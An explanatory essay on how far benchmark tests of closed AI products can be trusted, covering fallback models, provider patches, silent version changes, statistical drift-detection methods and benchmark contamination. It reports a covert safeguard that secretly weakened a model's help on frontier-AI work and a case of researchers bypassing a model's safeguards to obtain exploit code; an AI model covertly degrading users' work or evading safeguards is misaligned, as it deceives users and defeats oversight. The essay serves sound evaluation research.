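0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9.

The blend scored 84.3. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to take over half-finished work. The 2.6-point gap could also be chance. When Ozelim and Zenil ran the two models separately and together on identical prompts, the blend behaved as expected. Merging the separate results gave a score of 0.91, and the combined product scored 0.92.

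### A safeguard that users could not see

All these calculations depend on knowing when a safeguard intervened. The system card of 9 June also described a safeguard that users could not detect. It applied to requests for help developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 itself would still answer such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (lists of numbers that shift the model's internal values as it runs), and fine-tuning a small number of weights. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

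Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 might help other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against the people most willing to break those terms.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from developers of open models and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. One critic called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible, admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a further statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy.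 It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, and that an invisible one could be narrower, which let it release the model sooner and with few false alarms. Under the new policy, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see a notice each time.

The revised system card confirms that the first version altered the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes, which Anthropic did not release, had caused repeated reasoning failures. A tester who saw such failures would probably have reported them as a weakness of the model.

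A safeguard that affects 0.03 per cent of traffic will hardly change an average over ordinary queries. It could, however, affect nearly every answer in a test made up entirely of questions about training infrastructure, and the tester would have no way to estimate f. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, raises the further worry that users will suspect interference whenever an answer seems odd. That suspicion has little basis for multiplication, since none of the safeguards Anthropic disclosed was aimed at arithmetic. But critics learned of this safeguard from the system card, not from testing the product, and another provider might not disclose a similar one.

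### When the whole product is what matters

A company that pays for Fable 5 may reasonably not care which component produces the answers. Davidovich and colleagues kept the fallback in their tests because it is part of what an organisation would use. This reasoning supports claims about the product. If a product multiplies 990 of 1,000 random pairs of six-digit numbers correctly, a buyer can rely on that score whether the model or a calculator produced the answers, as long as the product stays the same. The same reasoning can also count against a product. For a medical school that uses the API without a fallback, 79.7 per cent on MedQA is a better guide than 96.6, because a refused question doesn't help a student.

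Buyers still need a test that resembles their own work. Fable 5's classifiers would rarely interrupt an accountant but would often interrupt a geneticist, and Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Anthropic suspended access to the model in June and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the product then scored 54.8 per cent on Mercor's coding benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June, while its results on office work had barely changed.

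The reply does not justify claims about the model on its own, such as whether it can multiply without a calculator, whether its training was better than a rival's, or what a thief could do with its weights. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers passed those tasks to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested the same weights under the name Mythos 5, they scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing software exploits.

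## Do providers patch failures after they are publicised?

Providers can also change a product in response to complaints. A *patch* is a change meant to remove a particular reported failure, using an instruction, a filter, a tool or further training. Rogers wrote that published failures give companies free material for fixing the reported cases. If a product multiplies 483,917 by 620,458 correctly only because its provider patched that mistake after a screenshot went viral, the right answer is poor evidence about other pairs of numbers. But outsiders rarely see a patch being made, and one well-known attempt to catch OpenAI patching a failure went wrong.

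### An accusation that failed

Gary Smith, an economist, put a series of odd questions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and reported on 3 January 2022 that it did badly. He asked four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and the fourth was a question about whether he had a TV. He tried again on 18 March, as he described in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*, and got the same sensible warning both times he asked. He also repeated a question about why Donald Trump's tweets should correlate with the temperature in Pyongyang, which had produced eight silly answers in January. This time the model always replied that there was no known reason.

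Smith listed seven questions on which GPT-3's answers improved overnight. On 18 March, for example, GPT-3 gave no definite answer when asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and on 19 March it recommended the match. Smith had read in an OpenAI document that about 40 contractors had labelled data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, and he concluded that they were correcting the answers by hand.

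The statistician Andrew Gelman publicised the claim on his blog, under a headline about an army of humans fixing GPT's bad answers. An OpenAI spokesperson then told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company did not hire copywriters to edit generated answers. Smith said he had been mistaken, and Gelman changed the headline and called his post misleading.

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the contractors instead wrote good answers to prompts that customers had submitted and ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 using these answers and rankings, and the resulting model wrote its own replies.

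A company's denial is weak evidence by itself, but the dates support this one. The training prompts came from users of an earlier InstructGPT model, deployed in January 2021, and OpenAI trained the models it released in January 2022 on the same human feedback. That feedback is unlikely to have included questions Smith published the same month.

### What had changed by March

For the stairs question, the count of good answers shows very little. Smith got one sensible answer out of four in January and two out of two in March, which makes three out of six. If nothing had changed, those three were equally likely to fall anywhere among the six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose which two attempts took place in March, and in three of them both answers are sensible:

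C(3, 2) / C(6, 2) = 3/15 = 20%.

An unchanged model would therefore do this well in March one time in five. The Pyongyang question is better evidence. "Every time" means at least two answers, and if only two answers out of ten were sensible, the chance that both came in March is 1 in 45. The wording of the replies to the stairs question also suggests a change. That question had produced four different replies in January, and getting the same reply twice in March is odd if the software was still picking words with as much randomness as before. Smith was probably right that either the model or its settings had changed.

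OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API on 27 January 2022, as Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported the same day. The previous default was an older GPT-3 model that continued the text users typed. Jan Leike of OpenAI told Axios that if someone asked the old model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing what would come next on a random web page. InstructGPT gave a simple answer about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

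According to Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI announced another model, text-davinci-002, on 15 March, three days before Smith's second round. OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* lists it as the latest version of GPT-3. Smith wrote only "GPT-3", so readers cannot tell from his article which model he used on any of the dates. If he accepted the default each time, he compared a model that continues text with one that OpenAI had trained to answer questions, and the second was likely to give better answers.

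This doesn't explain what happened overnight. OpenAI may have switched Smith's default to text-davinci-002 between 18 and 19 March, but its announcement gives no date for a switch. The improvement could also be due to chance. Smith seems to have chosen the seven questions because the first answers were poor, so only the second answers need explaining. If the model answered such questions sensibly half the time, it would give seven good answers in a row once in 128 tries. If it answered them sensibly 80 per cent of the time, it would do so about once in five tries, but Smith would have needed to ask about 35 questions to find seven poor answers, and he did not report how many he asked.

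Readers reran two of the questions soon afterwards. The campfire question produced several different answers, including one that recommended either a match or a bat. The question about whether sour milk improves grape juice kept producing the sentence Smith had reported, even at the highest randomness setting.

On 19 March, after getting a good answer about the campfire, Smith also tried a variant. He asked whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, and again got the reply from GPT-3 that there was no definitive answer. He took this as confirmation that people had corrected only the answer to the original question. Trying a variant was a good idea, but he needed many more. If a model gave hedged answers at random half the time, a quarter of such trials would produce a good answer to the first question and a hedged answer to the second.

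### Patches that providers have acknowledged

The clearest cases are those where the provider documented the change. In 2024 many people asked chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry", and the chatbots often answered two. Counting letters is hard for a language model because it receives text as tokens, not letters. Anthropic's *System prompts* shows that the company addressed this weakness in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, by telling the model to number each word, letter or character before giving a total.

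Another line in that prompt dealt with classic puzzles, because models tended to give the well-known answer even if someone had altered a premise. Anthropic therefore told Claude to quote every premise word for word before going on, to check that the puzzle was not a new variant.

The prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released a few months later, contain neither line. Anthropic may have trained the new models not to need the instructions. Claude 4 still counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, which would be expected whether Anthropic had trained it on counting in general or only on that famous word.

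The software developer Simon Willison reads a system prompt as a list of "all of the things the model used to do" before someone told it not to. But the removal of a line is weak evidence that the provider has solved the problem for good. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably because the new model no longer overused them. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reported that less than five months later the rule was in the prompt for another model, Claude Fable 5.1.

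*Claude 3.7 System Prompt* quotes advice from Anthropic's Amanda Askell on how to write such prompts. She suggests collecting messages on which the model fails and finding a prompt that fixes those failures. The writer then looks for messages to which the model misapplies the new instructions, corrects the prompt, and adds more tests. This method can start from a single reported failure and end with an instruction that covers a class of questions, as the letter-counting line does.

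The prompt for Fable 5.1 also shows how a single exchange can mislead a tester. It includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample reply, Claude recognises the character as Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers an axolotl on a skateboard instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Claude returned the sample reply almost word for word. A tester who had not read the prompt might have thought Claude came up with the axolotl idea itself.

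Publishing a prompt lets testers measure the effect of a line in it. Anthropic's prompts apply to its website and apps but not its API, so a tester can send letter-counting questions through the API with and without the line and compare the scores. The result may not carry over to every chat, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and that version is used only in some chats with web search turned off.

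Other companies have acknowledged fixes too. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, included advice to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day. Google removed some summaries for particular searches. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote on 30 May that the company had also made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satirical content. A user who repeated the question about rocks and saw no summary could not tell whether Google had removed it for that search or made the system better at recognising jokes.

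In July 2025, xAI reported two problems with its model Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. xAI said it had changed the system prompt to deal with both problems. Providers make other changes without announcing them or, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, in a form that users cannot see.

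### From a blocked answer to a better model

Suppose a closed model gets 483,917 × 620,458 wrong and a screenshot of the answer spreads. The provider could block the question, give it a fixed reply, add a line to the system prompt, or connect the model to a calculator. It could fine-tune the model on the right answer to this one question, or on thousands of multiplication problems. It could also do nothing about multiplication and later release a better model that happens to get the answer right.

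The table lists these changes roughly from narrowest to broadest, with the results each should produce. Close variants are other pairs of six-digit numbers. Distant variants include twenty-digit numbers, division, and word problems that require multiplication.

| Change | Exact question | Close variants | Distant variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or fixed reply | A refusal, or the same reply every time | Old errors, unless the filter also catches them | Old errors |
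| Line in the system prompt | Right, but perhaps only in products that use the prompt | Better if the line describes the whole class | Little change, or new errors if the model misapplies the line |
| Tool | Right when the tool is on and the model uses it | Right under the same conditions | Right if the tool covers the task and the model sets up the calculation properly |
| Training on the example | Right | Mostly old errors; the model may even repeat the trained answer for slightly different numbers | Old errors |
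| Training on the class | Right in most cases | About as good as the exact question | Some improvement, smaller for less similar tasks |
| Better model | Probably right | Better | Better, along with many unrelated tasks; a few old successes may be lost |

Retesting the exact question is nearly useless for telling these changes apart, because most of them correct the answer. Close variants of the question distinguish training on the example from training on the class. Distant variants can help distinguish training on the class from a better model, but less clearly, because both may improve the answers. A prompt line can be as narrow as a fixed reply or as broad as a rule about all counting, so its place in the order is only approximate.

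Only some of these changes give the product a new ability. If a provider responds to a complaint by training a model on many multiplication problems, and the model then solves new ones, the complaint is no reason to discount the result. Similarly, a child who gets a sum wrong but can do others like it after an explanation has learned to do such sums.

Training may also bring out something the model could already do. InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training, so OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. If so, the failures in January were partly failures to get good answers that the model could have given. OpenAI also found that training on customers' tasks could make the model worse at some academic language tests, and it mixed in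 some of the original training data to limit this. A retest should therefore include questions that the old model got right.

### Retesting old failures

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about that omission, among other points, in 2022. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had tested GPT-3 in August 2020 with prompts about everyday situations. In one, a dining table had to go through a doorway that was too narrow for it. GPT-3 proposed removing the door, cutting it in half with a table saw and taking off the top half.

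In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that an earlier model, GPT-2, had failed. The newer version got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. To check whether OpenAI had added answers to Marcus's examples by hand, he also tried a similar question in each case, and found no sign that it had.

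In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models had improved but denied that they understood the world. He also passed on a suggestion that OpenAI might have added the published examples to its training data, and pointed out that outsiders could not check because the company kept the data secret.

Alexander's results on similar questions are evidence against fixed replies and against training on the exact examples alone. They do not rule out training on classes of everyday questions, though that would improve more than the model's answers to the original examples. The evidence would be stronger if he had published the questions, because readers could judge how close they were to the originals.

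OpenAI could also have trained on the examples unintentionally. Marcus and Davis put their prompts and comments online with an August 2020 article, and OpenAI said that text-davinci-002's training data went up to June 2021. In their comments on the table problem, Marcus and Davis suggested tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs. The model Alexander tested answered that the legs should come off, which it may have worked out or picked up from the comments. Smith had tried the same prompt in March, and GPT-3 had proposed serving dinner in the dining room, a reasonable answer that was not in the comments.

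Marcus quotes a different objection from Davis, who pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model failed, so he could find improvements but not cases where the new model did worse. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the 2020 article on the newer version, he found fewer absurd answers and some new successes, but also some new failures. The overall improvement was much smaller than on Alexander's six questions.

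Retesting only failures can make a model appear to improve even when it has not changed. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis recorded 71 successes in 157 tests (about 45 per cent). They called these totals essentially meaningless because they had chosen difficult prompts and the list contained near-duplicates. Purely as an illustration, if a model had a 45 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every prompt, someone who retested six failures would get at least four correct answers about a quarter of the time.

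The original results show that this is a real concern. Marcus and Davis had most of their prompts run twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the likeliest next token and once with some randomness. GPT-3 failed the table prompt without randomness, but with randomness it said the table would have to come apart, which they counted as a success. On a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it succeeded without randomness and failed with it. Both prompts were among Alexander's six, and they accounted for two of the newer model's four clear successes. Smith had also used both prompts in March, and compared the new answers only with the old failures.

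A tester can avoid these difficulties by preparing before she publishes. Suppose she finds 40 multiplication problems that a product gets wrong on several attempts each. She publishes 20 of them, chosen at random, and keeps the rest private. After the next update she asks all 40 again. If the product now gets 18 of the published problems right and 9 of the unpublished ones, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a gap at least this large in favour of the published problems would occur about three times in a thousand if publication made no difference. If it gets 18 and 17 right, she has no good evidence of a patch limited to the published problems, though the provider might still have trained the model on multiplication. She could use a statistical test to detect a change in the model, but not to establish whether her complaint caused it.

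The provider has seen even the unpublished problems, because it received them as queries. OpenAI used customers' prompts to train InstructGPT, so another provider might train on a tester's queries. If the problems are multiplications, the tester can check for this by drawing new random pairs of six-digit numbers after the update. If the system now solves all 40 old problems but does no better on the new pairs than it did on random pairs before the update, the provider has probably fixed only the problems it received, without improving the system's multiplication in general.

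## Is the model tested today the one that was tested before?

Retesting a product after an update works only if the tester knows about the update, and she may not, because of the versioning problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe. A multiplication score from March may describe a product that has been replaced by June, even if the name is the same.

### How a named model changes or disappears

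One name often covers several models. When Michaelov and colleagues were writing, OpenAI's GPT-4o had three versions, dated May, August and November 2024, and the default could change with each release. Providers therefore offer *pinned versions*, dated names that they say will always refer to the same model. A tester who uses one still has to trust the provider that the model hasn't changed.

A provider can also change how it runs the same weights. It may move them to different chips or *quantize* them, which means storing each weight less precisely to save money. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) recounts that in 2025, infrastructure bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude worse for weeks before anyone noticed. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so they would have affected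 about 160 answers in a 1,000-problem test run at that time.

Providers eventually retire old models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat a test on them. A government can also force a withdrawal, as happened with Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

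Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day.

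Anthropic announced a new classifier but no new weights. The classifier sent more harmless coding requests to the fallback, Opus 4.8, than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model had got worse. The ten-point drop that Mercor measured on its coding benchmark may therefore reflect the classifier more than the model.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

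The best-known report of a model getting worse is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published in July 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

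All 500 numbers were prime, so a program could score 100 per cent by always answering yes, or zero by always answering no, without being able to tell a prime from a composite number (a product of smaller numbers). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested both versions on 500 composites. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The apparent loss of ability was mostly a change in the model's usual answer from yes to no. They concluded that the versions were equally bad at the task.

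Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own in a revised version that October. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated from their published breakdown.

| GPT-4 version | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June row confirms the habit of saying no. The March row is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because a version that called nearly everything prime could not have got 70 per cent of the composites right. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Both teams used numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95 per cent of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded those to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The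 March version could apparently recognise many composites with small factors but not those without, which is a much weaker skill than testing whether a number is prime.

The June version may have had the same skill without showing it. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, just enough for a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version's score fell to 59.6 per cent, while the June version's barely changed, at 51.0 per cent. Most of the March version's lead therefore depended on written working that the June version did not produce. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which they say come mainly from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. The experiment shows a large change in behaviour, but showing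 a lost capability would have required getting the June version to write out its working and finding that it still failed.

It is also unclear how sound the models' written working was. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the models usually listed the possible factors and then stated, without doing the divisions, that none divided the number. Chen and colleagues examined eight of the March version's answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic mistakes, but eight answers are too few to settle the question.

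GPT-3.5's score, by contrast, rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. In March it tended to answer "No" first and then work through the steps, sometimes reaching the opposite conclusion, but the marking counted the first answer. By June it usually worked through the steps first.

OpenAI offered both versions under separate dates, and the researchers chose them because they were different, so none of this shows that OpenAI changed a model in secret.

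### How to detect a change from outside

Repeating a test and comparing the scores is an unreliable way to detect that a model has changed. If a product's success rate on six-digit multiplication falls from 94 to 92 per cent, two tests of 1,000 fresh problems each will often fail to show the drop, because chance alone can produce a gap of that size. The scores also don't reflect changes that have no effect on whether the answers are correct.

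A *two-sample test* ignores whether the answers are right. The tester collects answers to the same prompts on two occasions, or from two providers, and asks whether one probability distribution could plausibly have produced both sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to whole passages of text. Their measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. They compute

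D = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If two replies from the same set agree in 12 positions on average, and two replies from different sets agree in only 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model has not changed, D should be close to zero. In trials on open-weight models that the researchers had quantized or otherwise altered, the test typically detected the change 77 per cent of the time, using about ten replies to each of 25 prompts.

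Chauvin and colleagues found a far cheaper test for APIs that return log probabilities, which researchers also used to infer models' hidden widths. They send only the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, and repeat this several times on each occasion. The log probabilities describe the model's prediction before the software picks a token, so the randomness of that choice does not affect them. They still vary a little, because the calculation depends slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling.

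To average out that noise, the researchers take the mean log probability of each token on each occasion. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two means for token i, and n tokens appear in the lists, then the distance between the occasions is

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Suppose three tokens have means of −0.50, −1.40 and −2.90 in March and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in April. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40, so their average, S, is 0.24.

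To judge whether 0.24 is a large distance, the tester needs to know how much S varies by chance. In a *permutation test*, the tester mixes all the replies from both months, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes S each time. If the month made no difference, the random groups should be about as far apart as the real ones. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give a distance of 0.24 or more, the estimated probability of getting such a gap by chance is 0.3 per cent, and the tester can conclude that something changed.

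One letter is enough because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, which affects its reply to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. With the single letter, a changed copy produced a larger distance than an unchanged one in about 92 per cent of comparisons, against 88 per cent for a test with 100 algebra questions and 67 per cent for Gao and colleagues' method. The single-letter test could detect even one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

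### Do closed models always drift?

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 *endpoints* every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The suspected changes to closed models included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure.

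Most of the endpoints the researchers monitored served open-weight models, which partly explains the figure of 34 out of 37. Rates are a fairer comparison. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in about 32 endpoint-years, or 1.1 per endpoint per year.

The monitoring suggests that drift depends on who runs the model, and does not support the view that closed models always drift. Someone who queries an open-weight model through a provider, instead of running a downloaded copy, depends on that provider much as a user of a closed model does. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 differed. Some were further from the released weights than an entirely different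 model would have been. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used in their trials, chance would account for only one or two of the 11.

The lack of detected changes in OpenAI's endpoints is also limited evidence that the models stayed the same. The 19 endpoints were monitored for a combined 6.9 years. If changes occur independently, finding none in that time is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year per endpoint. The researchers counted a change as suspected only if the distance S exceeded 1.0, which means that the typical token had become at least 2.7 times more or less likely, and stood out strongly from that endpoint's usual variation. They would have missed smaller updates. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, and the results don't cover ChatGPT, whose system prompt and tools can change while the model on the API stays the same.

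A detected change may also be trivial. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had adjusted the tokenizer. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

Many endpoints return no log probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a method for these endpoints that needs only the output tokens. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply. With the randomness setting at zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. On a border input, tiny variations in the calculation change which token is picked, so both appear across repeated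 requests. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one appears.

A tester can find border inputs simply by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one for 78 per cent of 131 endpoints, most of them cheap. For monitoring, they used five border inputs where they could and sent each one three times a day. If an unchanged model is equally likely to answer each input with either of two words, it will give three identical replies to every one of the five on only about one day in 1,000. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched an entry in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

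### Substitution or an honest difference?

A tester may also want to know whether a change matters, which a two-sample test may not show. The test can detect when a provider adds a default system prompt but still serves the advertised model, and when it quietly sends every tenth request to a cheaper model instead, because both changes affect the distribution of answers.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to tell the two apart. They start from the idea that an honest serving choice shifts all the replies together, whereas occasional substitution leaves most replies normal and adds a few odd ones. They run their own copy of the advertised model and use it to measure how surprising each reply is. The surprisal sₜ of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives it. If Hₜ is the surprisal the copy would expect at that point and σₜ² its variance, the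 score of the whole reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

A reply typical of the model scores near zero. The researchers choose the temperature (randomness setting) that brings the average score closest to zero, which accounts for most of the differences that legitimate configurations cause. They then count the replies that still score above 3 and raise an alarm if there are more than legitimate configurations produce. They set that limit by running their copy of the model under 16 to 19 such configurations.

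The method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints serving two open-weight models. But when the researchers left out configurations that discourage repetition, it wrongly flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of simulated audits. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method flagged the endpoint at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting with long replies, the method missed it more than 90 per cent of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

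API-TAIL requires the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed one. They can compare a closed model's answers only with its earlier answers or with those of the same model at another provider. A tester who scores a product on 1,000 multiplication problems in March can also record its replies to a few border inputs that day, then repeat those inputs for pennies before anyone cites the score in June. If the replies have changed, she should rerun the multiplication problems, because the change doesn't show whether the new version multiplies better, worse or equally well.

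## What can a benchmark score of a closed model support?

Companies announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, but a model can score highly on a maths benchmark without being good at maths, even if the model never changes. It may have seen the questions in training, the company may have published the best of many results, and the questions may test something much narrower than maths.

### How test questions get into training data

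Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where most benchmarks are available, so test questions or answers can end up in the training data. Researchers call this *contamination*. Developers commonly delete training text that shares too many strings of words with a benchmark, but this can miss reworded questions.

Researchers can also leak test questions to a model's developer by putting them to the model. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues estimated in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) how much test material researchers had given OpenAI in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but not on what they sent through the API. Of the 255 papers the team found, 212 contained a relevant evaluation of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 90 of those had used the website. Those 90 papers had exposed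 about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, in some cases with the correct answers. Most of these papers dated from before March 2023, when OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API, but some researchers were still using the website that September, often because it was free.

OpenAI could have trained on the 4.7 million samples, but outsiders do not know how many it used. The figure may also be too high, because the team assumed that researchers had sent a whole dataset unless their paper mentioned a smaller sample. On the other hand, questions can be useful to a developer even without the answers. Balloccu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model improved at a task after fine-tuning on related text and instructions, without the correct answers.

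Contamination is hard to detect in a closed model. A tester can enter the first half of a benchmark question and see whether the model completes it word for word. If it does, the question was probably in the training data. A failed attempt is weak evidence that it wasn't, because training on a question can raise a model's score even if the model can't recite it, and some products block output that closely copies their training text.

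### New questions for an old test

A better method is to write new questions just like the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. A model that did well on GSM8k only because it had seen the questions should do worse on GSM1k.

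The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Each writer saw three old problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answers differed. The team also discarded some problems to make the answers in both sets similar in size. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

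Some newer models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini showed little or no drop. A score of 80 per cent on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a small drop in one model could be chance, but a drop across a whole family is stronger evidence.

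The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have become good enough at such problems that having seen them before no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop in score, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Either way, these models could solve school problems they had not seen.

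Even the contaminated models could solve some new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6 per cent, but it still solved over half of them. Evidence that a model has seen a test therefore means that its score may be too high, but does not show that the model can only recite answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the drop tended to be larger in models that gave the text of the old test a higher probability. Outsiders generally can't repeat this check on closed models because those models don't supply such probabilities.

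Testing a model on new problems of the same kind will not reveal every form of preparation. If a developer trains a model on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8k, the model should improve on both GSM8k and the new problems. It will have learned to solve such problems, but its score will be weaker evidence of its ability in other kinds of maths.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They fine-tuned a model several times, keeping the total amount of training the same but raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions of the kind people ask on the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks.

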